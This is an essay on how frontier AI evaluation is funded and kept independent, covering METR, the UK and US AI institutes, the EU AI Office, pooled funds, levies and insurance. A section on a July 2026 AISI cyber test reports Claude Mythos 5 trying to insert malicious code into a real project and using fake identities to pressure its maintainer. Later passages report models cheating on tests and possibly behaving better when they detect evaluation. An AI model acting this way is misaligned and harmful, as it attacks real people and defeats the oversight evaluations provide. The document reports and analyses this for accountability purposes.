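The personal connections are easier to document. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. The reply addresses the timing of that investigation, but METR has since agreed to assess OpenAI again. METR could keep the investigator off the new assessment, or at least disclose the marriage in its report.

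Curi also mentioned an Anthropic employee who had recently left to work at METR. In a 2025 progress report, METR announced that it had hired Tom Cunningham, an economist who had most recently worked at OpenAI. METR also has ties to donors, since another employee had previously spent seven years at Longview Philanthropy.

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating their models. They are right about the skills, and INPO borrows much of its technical staff from the utilities for the same reason. But a former employee may still have friends or shares at the old company, or hope to go back. Friendships are harder for an evaluator to address than shares, which it can ask its staff to sell.

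These ties don't show that METR has softened a finding, and Curi reported no case of a donor or developer changing one. Bak-Coleman says the argument is about how the field is structured and how far the public can trust it, regardless of the intentions of the people in it.

### A standard written by evaluators

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, which the evaluator Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. METR was among the first to use it, in a May 2026 report on frontier risks. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard has large gaps. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

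The Forum could fix much of this by requiring evaluators to disclose job offers and jobs held in the past few years, and to ask their larger donors about AI investments. Some donors might refuse to answer and give elsewhere. METR has $71 million in new commitments, so it can more easily afford to lose a few donors than a smaller evaluator could.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. No rule that binds only evaluators could do that, so the AI Evaluator Forum also makes demands of the companies in its open letter of September 2026. It asks that evaluators have the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees, be able to speak to the developer's board without going through management, and be protected against retaliatory lawsuits.

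The letter, which now has more than 200 signatories according to Transluce's *Governance*, calls for protection against retaliation in general, but not specifically for developers to guarantee access to the next model. A developer unhappy with METR's last report could quietly give the next assignment to another evaluator. A contract covering several future models would make that harder, and so would a law that let someone other than the developer decide which evaluators get access.

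## Government AI institutes: evaluation paid for by taxpayers

Unlike METR, a government can pass a law that forces developers to hand over their models, and can use classified information to test them. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and about a year later the institutes were jointly testing new Anthropic and OpenAI models before release. But neither government gave its institute the power to make developers hand over a model. The British institute still publishes critical findings about the companies that cooperate with it, while the American one has stopped publishing.

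### Budgets and powers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a research organization inside a government ministry. It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It often tests models before their release. On its blog, AISI describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations," so either company could refuse to provide its next model.

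The American body belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and has far less money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its budget at $11 million and the request for fiscal year 2027 at $28 million, although the same request would cut NIST's laboratory funding by 14%. IFP, a think tank, puts the current operating budget at $15 million. Jay Obernolte, a congressman sponsoring a bill to establish the center in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

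The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest formal powers. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies with the law, or if the model may pose risks to the EU as a whole. The Commission can demand access, including to source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act scheduled enforcement to start in August 2026. The office also buys advice from contractors, including METR.

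However, the Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it gives the AI Office no clear right to run the kind of early tests that developers voluntarily let AISI run.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US center | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry, with no law of its own | Part of NIST; bills in Congress would write it into law | The AI Act |
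| Access to models | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary | Compulsory for models on the EU market |
| Publication | Regular, including critical results on named models | Stopped in 2026 | Must protect trade secrets |
| Can a developer refuse? | Yes | Yes | Only at the risk of a fine |

### Three names in three years

The American institute began under President Biden, when leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ARI, an advocacy group, welcomed this as a continuation of the institute's core mission, and the center continued to test models.

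But the center also acquired a commercial purpose. In its 2027 request, NIST says the extra money would help American AI spread abroad and strengthen the country's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors," as well as pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats. The commercial aim gives the center a reason to find flaws in Chinese models and to avoid embarrassing American developers. Its published evaluations of the Chinese developer DeepSeek found serious security weaknesses. Those findings may be correct, but a tester with a stake in one side's sales has a conflict of interest even if taxpayers cover all its costs.

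On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. In a letter to two White House officials, Sen. Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, cited reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its findings and asked the officials to let it keep publishing where possible (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026).

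The center and AISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3, and the assessment appeared on AISI's blog in July. By November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government fired one director in April after only days in the job, and that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST now runs the center as well.

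The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the center more money and attention.

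The testing rules are also secret. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A nonprofit sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. NHTSA has been slow to update its crash ratings, but car buyers can read the criteria and the results.

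### The test that reached a real software project

In July 2026 AISI was measuring how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To see the models' full abilities, AISI left them connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took action against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

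Nine of those ten runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs in total. In the worst case, the model tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The tenth run involved an OpenAI model, which AISI had tested 35 times.

AISI published its report a week after discovering the incident, and it accepted some of the blame. It had not been monitoring the agents in real time, and it had misconfigured some of the instructions so that the task seemed impossible without breaking the rules. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

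AISI then spent nearly three months investigating why. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, but its reasons for thinking so were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models had similar problems to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that evaluators should treat such behavior as important evidence even when a model appears to think it is in a simulation.

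Public money paid for a long investigation that no client had ordered, and AISI could compare competing developers' models because it worked for none of them. But AISI could switch off the filters only because the developers trusted it to do so, not because it was publicly funded. A private evaluator with the same permission and enough staff could have run the same test.

AISI was also investigating an incident that it had helped cause. The more the model was to blame, the better AISI's precautions would look. Anthropic had the opposite interest, and published its own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as AISI's findings. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models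 behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated. The first explanation would be much better for Anthropic. Because both the tester and the developer published, readers could compare their accounts.

In August AISI also planned to have METR review the incident. METR would be a better judge than AISI itself, but it would be reviewing one of its own funders.

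A public tester also has to answer to elected politicians. In September, Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament about AISI's incident and those at OpenAI and Anthropic (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). A private evaluator could have kept a similar mistake quiet unless a contract or law required disclosure.

### What a government can take back

The American center shows how quickly a government can weaken its own tester, even without an election. The same administration apparently wanted the center to be larger but quieter. Gates and Szakal presented the request to more than double its budget on June 16, 2026, a week after the reports that the White House was restricting its work.

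AISI has done better, and has kept its funding and its freedom to publish under Labour, even though a Conservative government founded it. But it has an interim director, and its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The adviser role gives AISI influence but also puts it close to politicians who want AI companies to invest in Britain. A minister would also not need to repeal a law to silence it.

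A statute could make this harder by requiring the institute to publish its results. A bill from Rep. Lieu's office would add the American center to an existing law on AI research. Legislators could still cut its budget each year, a risk that Stiftung Warentest escaped with its endowment.

### Hiring against the developers

Frontier developers can pay researchers several times what a government normally does. Suppose AISI's 100 technical staff cost £150,000 each and the developers would pay them £500,000 (both figures are invented). Matching the developers would add £35 million a year, more than half of AISI's budget. At the $400,000 per evaluator assumed for Accenture, the American center's $10 million would pay for 25 people, with nothing left for other expenses.

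That is very few if an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that it does, because nobody can audit a role without a matching expert.

Lower pay has not stopped AISI from hiring well. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Some people will evidently accept less money for interesting work and some influence over policy. They may also go back to the developers, so AISI shares METR's problem of staff evaluating the work of former and possibly future colleagues. The American center has lost staff as well, but given the events of 2026, pay is only one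 of the likely reasons.

### Access by permission

AISI has criticized developers without obviously losing their cooperation. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In July it had found models cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability. Developers have good reason to tolerate the criticism, because turning away the government's testers would look bad and might lead to a law that compels access. How strong that reason is depends on the threat of a law, which is weak in the United States. The White House accord is voluntary, and the administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies comply.

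Developers also give money to projects connected to AISI. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI runs, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund does not pay for tests of OpenAI's models, and the pledge equals only about 8% of AISI's yearly budget.

Under a British plan announced in October, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That is three times what AISI receives in a year. If the laboratory ever tests those companies' models, it will depend on them much as a private evaluator with free credits does, however much taxpayers contribute.

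### Which work the state should keep

The main argument for public evaluators is that only a state can compel access and handle classified risks. Compelling access does require a law, but the law can give that access to evaluators outside government. Illinois will require developers to undergo audits by private auditors, and the European Commission can appoint outside experts to use its powers.

The argument about classified risks is stronger. Judging whether a model could help an enemy attack a power grid may require knowledge of that grid's weaknesses, or of the enemy's methods, that a government won't share widely. In his letter, Budd accepts that the NSA has this expertise and asks for CAISI to work beside the agency. But a government can keep a dangerous method secret without keeping everything else secret. Canada's AI safety institute has proposed a sensible compromise, described in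 AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators would state clearly what they tested and how, and withhold only details that could help an attacker or spoil the test.

The nine audit regimes that Stein and colleagues compared suggest how public bodies and private auditors could divide the work. Public bodies were more involved where the audit used sensitive information, where checking a company's claims was expensive, and where the risks were uncertain and could seriously harm outsiders. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in writing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and a public body supervises them.

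Stein and colleagues argue that public bodies should take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private evaluators could do most of the tests that only require sending a model questions and reading its answers, and could audit a company's security and management under public supervision. Their cases are mostly American and don't show which division works best, but the reasoning fits AI well, since a developer will be most reluctant to show a private firm the material that matters most.

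Public bodies are also good candidates to develop test methods, which other evaluators can then use for free. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. In July 2026 an international network of public institutes, including the British, American and European ones, completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators.

Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees to do its share of the auditing. AISI, in a much smaller country, already has more than 100 technical staff. The American center could not employ hundreds of evaluators even on the $28 million it has requested.

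## Pooled funds, levies and insurance for AI evaluation

AI developers could also pay for evaluation together, as America's nuclear utilities pay for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie proposed that the largest AI companies pay into a fund that would choose the evaluators. Legislatures could make such contributions compulsory. Insurers could require tests before they agree to cover a developer's losses. None of these arrangements yet pays for regular testing of frontier models.

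### The AI Assessment Fund

Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so the fund would grow as companies built more data centers. Koivula and Tlaie used 2025 spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, which gives contributions of roughly $10 million to $50 million each. They consider this comparable to what large American companies pay for financial audits. Donors could also contribute.

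A nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide which evaluators qualify based on their record of finding weaknesses in models and on their own security. It would also approve test methods and update them as the technology changed. Evaluators would rotate between companies after a set period. They could report attempts by companies to interfere through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

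The sanctions are the hardest part to make work. Contributions are voluntary, so a company facing a penalty could stop contributing and withhold its next model from evaluators. INPO's members, by contrast, face pressure from their regulator and insurers. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will eventually charge less to companies that accept credible evaluations, which would give companies some reason to stay.

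Basing contributions on capital spending also charges the owner of the computers rather than the developer using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, and rent is not capital spending, so a developer could train the world's most capable model and owe the fund very little. Charging a percentage of all spending on computing, owned or rented, would be fairer, though companies would have to show the administrator their bills.

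The fund would also have to decide what kind of work to buy. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes three uses for outside evaluators: confirming the developer's own tests, testing the model by different methods, and adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A pooled fund has little reason to pay for extra staff, since the developer gets most of the benefit. The same report leaves developers to decide when to bring in evaluators and how deeply to involve them. If a fund chose the evaluators but left those decisions to the developers, it would take over only part of the selector's role.

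### What became of the AI Safety Fund

Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the new fund, perhaps by expanding one it already has. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, that fund dates from October 2023 and has a little over $10 million. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and donors such as Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, who also back METR. METR thinks a single two-month investigation would cost about as much as the fund has raised in three years.

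The fund has made two rounds of grants. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported in December 2025 that the second round gave over $5 million to 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals. They included SecureBio, several universities and Faculty, which now leads Accenture's work at Anthropic. The grants support research, such as ways to detect an AI agent that secretly works against its instructions. This research may produce better tests, but the fund doesn't send evaluators to examine a particular company's next model.

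The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, ran the fund at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum, which is the developers' association, now manages money that the developers gave and plans to spend what is left on "narrowly-scoped research projects". Nothing suggests that the companies pushed Meridian out. But Meridian's role, which Koivula and Tlaie cite as a precedent for independent management, lasted less than two years. A new fund would need rules for replacing its administrator that don't hand control to the contributors by default.

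### What 0.05% would buy

Spending on AI has grown since Koivula and Tlaie made their estimate. The following example shows what their percentage might raise in 2026, on these assumptions:

- The contributors together spend $600 billion on general-purpose AI during the year. This is an illustrative total, equal to six companies at the top of Koivula and Tlaie's 2025 range.
- All of them pay 0.05%, which comes to $300 million.
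- Administration takes 10% and research into new tests takes 20%, leaving $210 million.
- Each investigation costs $10 million. METR expected a two-month investigation to cost more than this, so the answer is an upper limit.

The fund could then pay for 21 investigations a year, or about four for each of five developers. That is enough to have investigators inside every company for eight months of the year. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

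| Assumption changed | Money for investigations | Cost of each | Investigations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $210m | $10m | 21 |
| Only half of the spending counts as AI development | $105m | $10m | 10 |
| Each investigation costs twice as much | $210m | $20m | 10 |
| Developers supply $4m of computing credits free each time | $210m | $6m | 35 |

The last row uses the rate at which METR consumed credits during its six days at OpenAI. This scenario funds the most investigations, but only by again relying on in-kind support that a developer could withdraw.

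Salaries can't explain most of METR's price, since ten investigators earning $1 million a year each would cost less than $2 million for two months. Computing is probably the largest expense, and the developers sell it, so much of the fund's money would go back to its contributors. The fund would therefore cost them less than it appears to, and the evaluator would become their paying customer.

A pooled fund could have paid for METR to run a longer investigation at OpenAI with more people, but money would not have solved every problem METR had there. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* complained that the investigators could examine only one week of activity and answer only seven set questions. The investigators also could not query the model behind about 95% of the activity, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not access either. To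 get better terms, a fund would have to write them into the membership contract before anything went wrong.

### Capture and antitrust

Setting contributions as a percentage of spending gives the biggest spender the most influence. If one company accounted for half of the spending in the example, its departure would cut the number of investigations from 21 to 10. The risk of losing that money could influence the administrator even if the company had no seat on the board. Contributions committed several years ahead would help, as would a reserve large enough to cover a year or two without the largest member.

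Like nuclear utilities, AI companies that contribute to a pooled fund would have a reason to want a careless rival examined closely. They would have much less reason to pay for tests of a danger that all their models share, because every model might fail. A fund they controlled could therefore be strict with individual companies and still neglect the most important risk. This is a good reason not to let contributors choose the test methods.

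Antitrust law limits how closely contributors to a pooled fund can cooperate. American companies may work together on safety research and standards, but competitors may not agree to fix prices, restrict output or shut out a supplier. A pooled fund risks doing all three. If a handful of developers jointly set evaluators' fees, they could hold those fees down. An evaluator that the fund rejected might call the decision a boycott. An agreement to release no model until the fund's evaluator had approved it would be the most sensitive step, because it would restrict output even if the motive were safety.

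A nonprofit administrator helps, as Koivula and Tlaie suggest, but doesn't remove the danger. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned the society's safety code for boilers. An executive from the company that dominated the market for a boiler safety device sat on the committee that interpreted the code. The executive and the committee's chairman, who worked for Hartford Steam Boiler, arranged for the society to send a letter implying that a new competitor's device was unsafe. Salespeople then showed the letter to customers. The US Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although it was a nonprofit and had gained nothing from the scheme.

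An AI fund would be safest if its administrator set fees and chose evaluators under published criteria, let rejected evaluators appeal, and kept each contributor's unpublished results from the others. Each developer would decide for itself whether to release a model. The companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan, but a letter would not stop a private lawsuit.

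These precautions also weaken the fund, because it could publish a damning report but could not organize its members to act on it. A legislature could require companies to act on such reports and to pay for the evaluations.

### The levy behind America's audit regulator

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, is funded by a levy. It writes auditing standards, inspects the firms that audit listed companies and disciplines those that do poor work. Listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so the levy adds a check on auditors' work but doesn't remove the conflict of interest created by that payment.

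Every year the PCAOB sets a budget and a levy, called the accounting support fee, which it divides between listed companies and securities brokers. The fee can't exceed the costs that the budget allows the board to recover. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve both the budget and the fee. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes a ten-month process. The PCAOB explained its plans in March 2025 and then submitted a preliminary budget, to which the SEC responded in November. The PCAOB adopted its final budget in December, and the SEC approved it on January 22, 2026.

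The SEC can reduce the PCAOB's income, but audit firms and their clients can't do so by complaining about an inspection. The SEC approved a PCAOB budget of $362 million for 2026, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the levy by 18.4% to $306 million, according to CFO Dive. It also cut the PCAOB chair's pay by 52% and the other board members' pay by 42%. *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget*, a bulletin from the law firm King & Spalding, quotes SEC chair Paul Atkins calling oversight of the PCAOB "a crucial check" on its authority over audit firms. Atkins also said that the levy "functions as a tax" on the companies that pay it.

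The White House budget office applies automatic federal spending cuts to the PCAOB, even though taxpayers don't fund it. In 2026 the PCAOB had to hold back $20.6 million, or 5.7% of its budget, but it could spend the $22.8 million it had held back in 2025.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the provision was removed in the Senate. In August 2026 the PCAOB was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn (2026), *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In November it approved a 2027 budget of $350 million, a further 3% cut, which still needs the SEC's consent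 (Umesh (2026), *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

These changes don't prove that inspections have become weaker. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget board member salaries in historic move* did not consider the 9.4% reduction a major cut, and the PCAOB still expected to have 817 employees at the end of 2026, down from 864. The PCAOB remains far better funded than any AI evaluator. But a levy doesn't protect a regulator from politicians who think it is too powerful. Similar pay cuts would do more damage in AI, where a public evaluator already struggles to match developers' salaries.

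An AI levy would also have far fewer payers than the PCAOB's, which falls on thousands of companies. Most of those companies have little reason to lobby over their share. With five or six payers, each would get a bill for tens of millions of dollars and would probably know the officials who set it. Congress could reduce the lobbying pressure by writing the formula and a minimum budget into law, approving several years of funding at a time and exempting the money from automatic cuts. But these protections would also make it harder to discipline an evaluator that wasted the money.

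### AVERI's independence rules and assurance levels

In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues propose an AI version of the PCAOB. This nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. The paper appeared alongside the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI.

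The paper also proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that anyone moving between a developer and an auditor observe a waiting period. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a favorable auditor. Auditors could choose their own measures and widen an investigation in response to what they found. Companies could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions.

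These rules allow the developer to keep paying the auditor, which is why Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other payment models. The standard terms would probably help less than Gujarat's random assignment of auditors, because even if every auditor offered the same contract, a developer could still choose the one with a reputation for being the most lenient.

The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence a reader can place in the conclusions:

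- Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge particular systems. The paper recommends this as a minimum for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 gives auditors more private information and covers the company as a whole. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- Level 3 takes still less on trust, but is not yet feasible.
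- Level 4, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes it as strong enough to support treaties between countries.

The levels matter to a pooled fund because their costs differ so much. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the lowest level costs up to $600,000. At that price, the $210 million in the earlier example would buy 350 audits instead of 21 investigations. A fund that wanted to appear active might prefer the 350 audits, so it should state what level of assurance it is buying. Its reports should also state when they expire. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which for an AI model may happen within days or weeks.

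By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff members, according to The Decoder. The donors include former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston, employees of leading AI companies, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. Brundage welcomes the employees' donations, which METR would refuse, as a sign that people who know the companies well want more accountability.

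Because AVERI promotes audits and works on how they should be done, these gifts are less worrying than they would be for an organization that judges particular models. They could still affect how demanding AVERI's proposed rules are. AIUC has the opposite interest, since it gains when more companies need certification. Two of the paper's many co-authors work for AIUC and one works for UL Solutions.

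### What a strict insurer needs

Insurers are central to AVERI's plans. Brundage told Fortune that they could require evaluations before covering a developer, or a business that depends heavily on AI, and that "insurance moves fast." Hartford did something similar for boilers, but under conditions that frontier AI only partly meets. Its customers owned something that could plainly ruin them, explosions were frequent enough to price and happened one at a time, and an owner who wanted a policy had to accept the inspector.

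An insurer has no reason to test a model unless somebody will owe money when the model causes harm. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital might blame the criminal, the business whose account was used or the developer, and courts have settled little about how to divide responsibility. Koivula and Tlaie want clearer liability laws for this reason. Even with clear laws, insurers would have too little reason to buy tests that prevent losses far larger than their policies cover. If a policy pays at most $500 million and a disaster would cost $50 billion, a test that lowers the chance of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $50 million to the public but only $500,000 to the insurer. The insurer will not buy the test if it costs $5 million.

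Loss data is also scarce, particularly for catastrophes. Suppose five developers have each run frontier models for four years without a catastrophe, giving 20 developer-years of data. Even if the true risk were 10% a year for each developer, a record that clean would have a 12% chance of occurring. The insurer can't tell from the record whether to charge for a risk of 10% or 0.1%, and the models the record covers are already out of date. Smaller losses, such as those from a chatbot wrongly promising a customer a refund, are common enough for insurers to build up a useful history.

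AI losses may also happen at the same time. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will almost always pay $20 million or less. If every customer uses the same model and a single flaw causes all the claims at once, the insurer will usually pay nothing, but about once in a hundred years it will pay $1 billion. The average loss is $10 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs fifty times as much money on hand. Car insurers don't have this problem because their customers' crashes are largely independent.

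An insurer's threat to refuse cover works only on companies that need it. The largest developers can pay most claims themselves, and American law doesn't generally require them to insure against harm from their models. A startup selling AI agents to banks has a greater need for cover, because the banks may insist on it before they sign.

Insurers can also simply decline to cover AI instead of testing it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have asked governments about such exclusions and urge a quick decision either way. An insurer that excludes AI losses no longer has a financial reason to care how well anyone tested the model, though its customers may look for a specialist insurer.

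AIUC hopes to be that specialist. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents' security, safety, reliability, data protection, accountability and effects on society. Like Hartford, AIUC combines a standard, regular testing and insurance, but its incentive to test strictly depends on who pays the claims. If AIUC bears a good part of the losses, lax certification will cost it money. If it mainly arranges policies and other insurers bear the losses, it will be closer to a certifier that earns fees from the companies it approves, and those insurers will have to do the checking.

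Insurance therefore looks most promising for businesses that use AI agents, where errors are frequent and mostly hurt the customer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments bring in frontier developers by requiring explicit cover for AI risks before buying from them. That would give insurers some power to insist on tests. But if no insurer would sell the cover at a price a developer would pay, the government would have to drop the requirement, do without the model or take on the risk itself.
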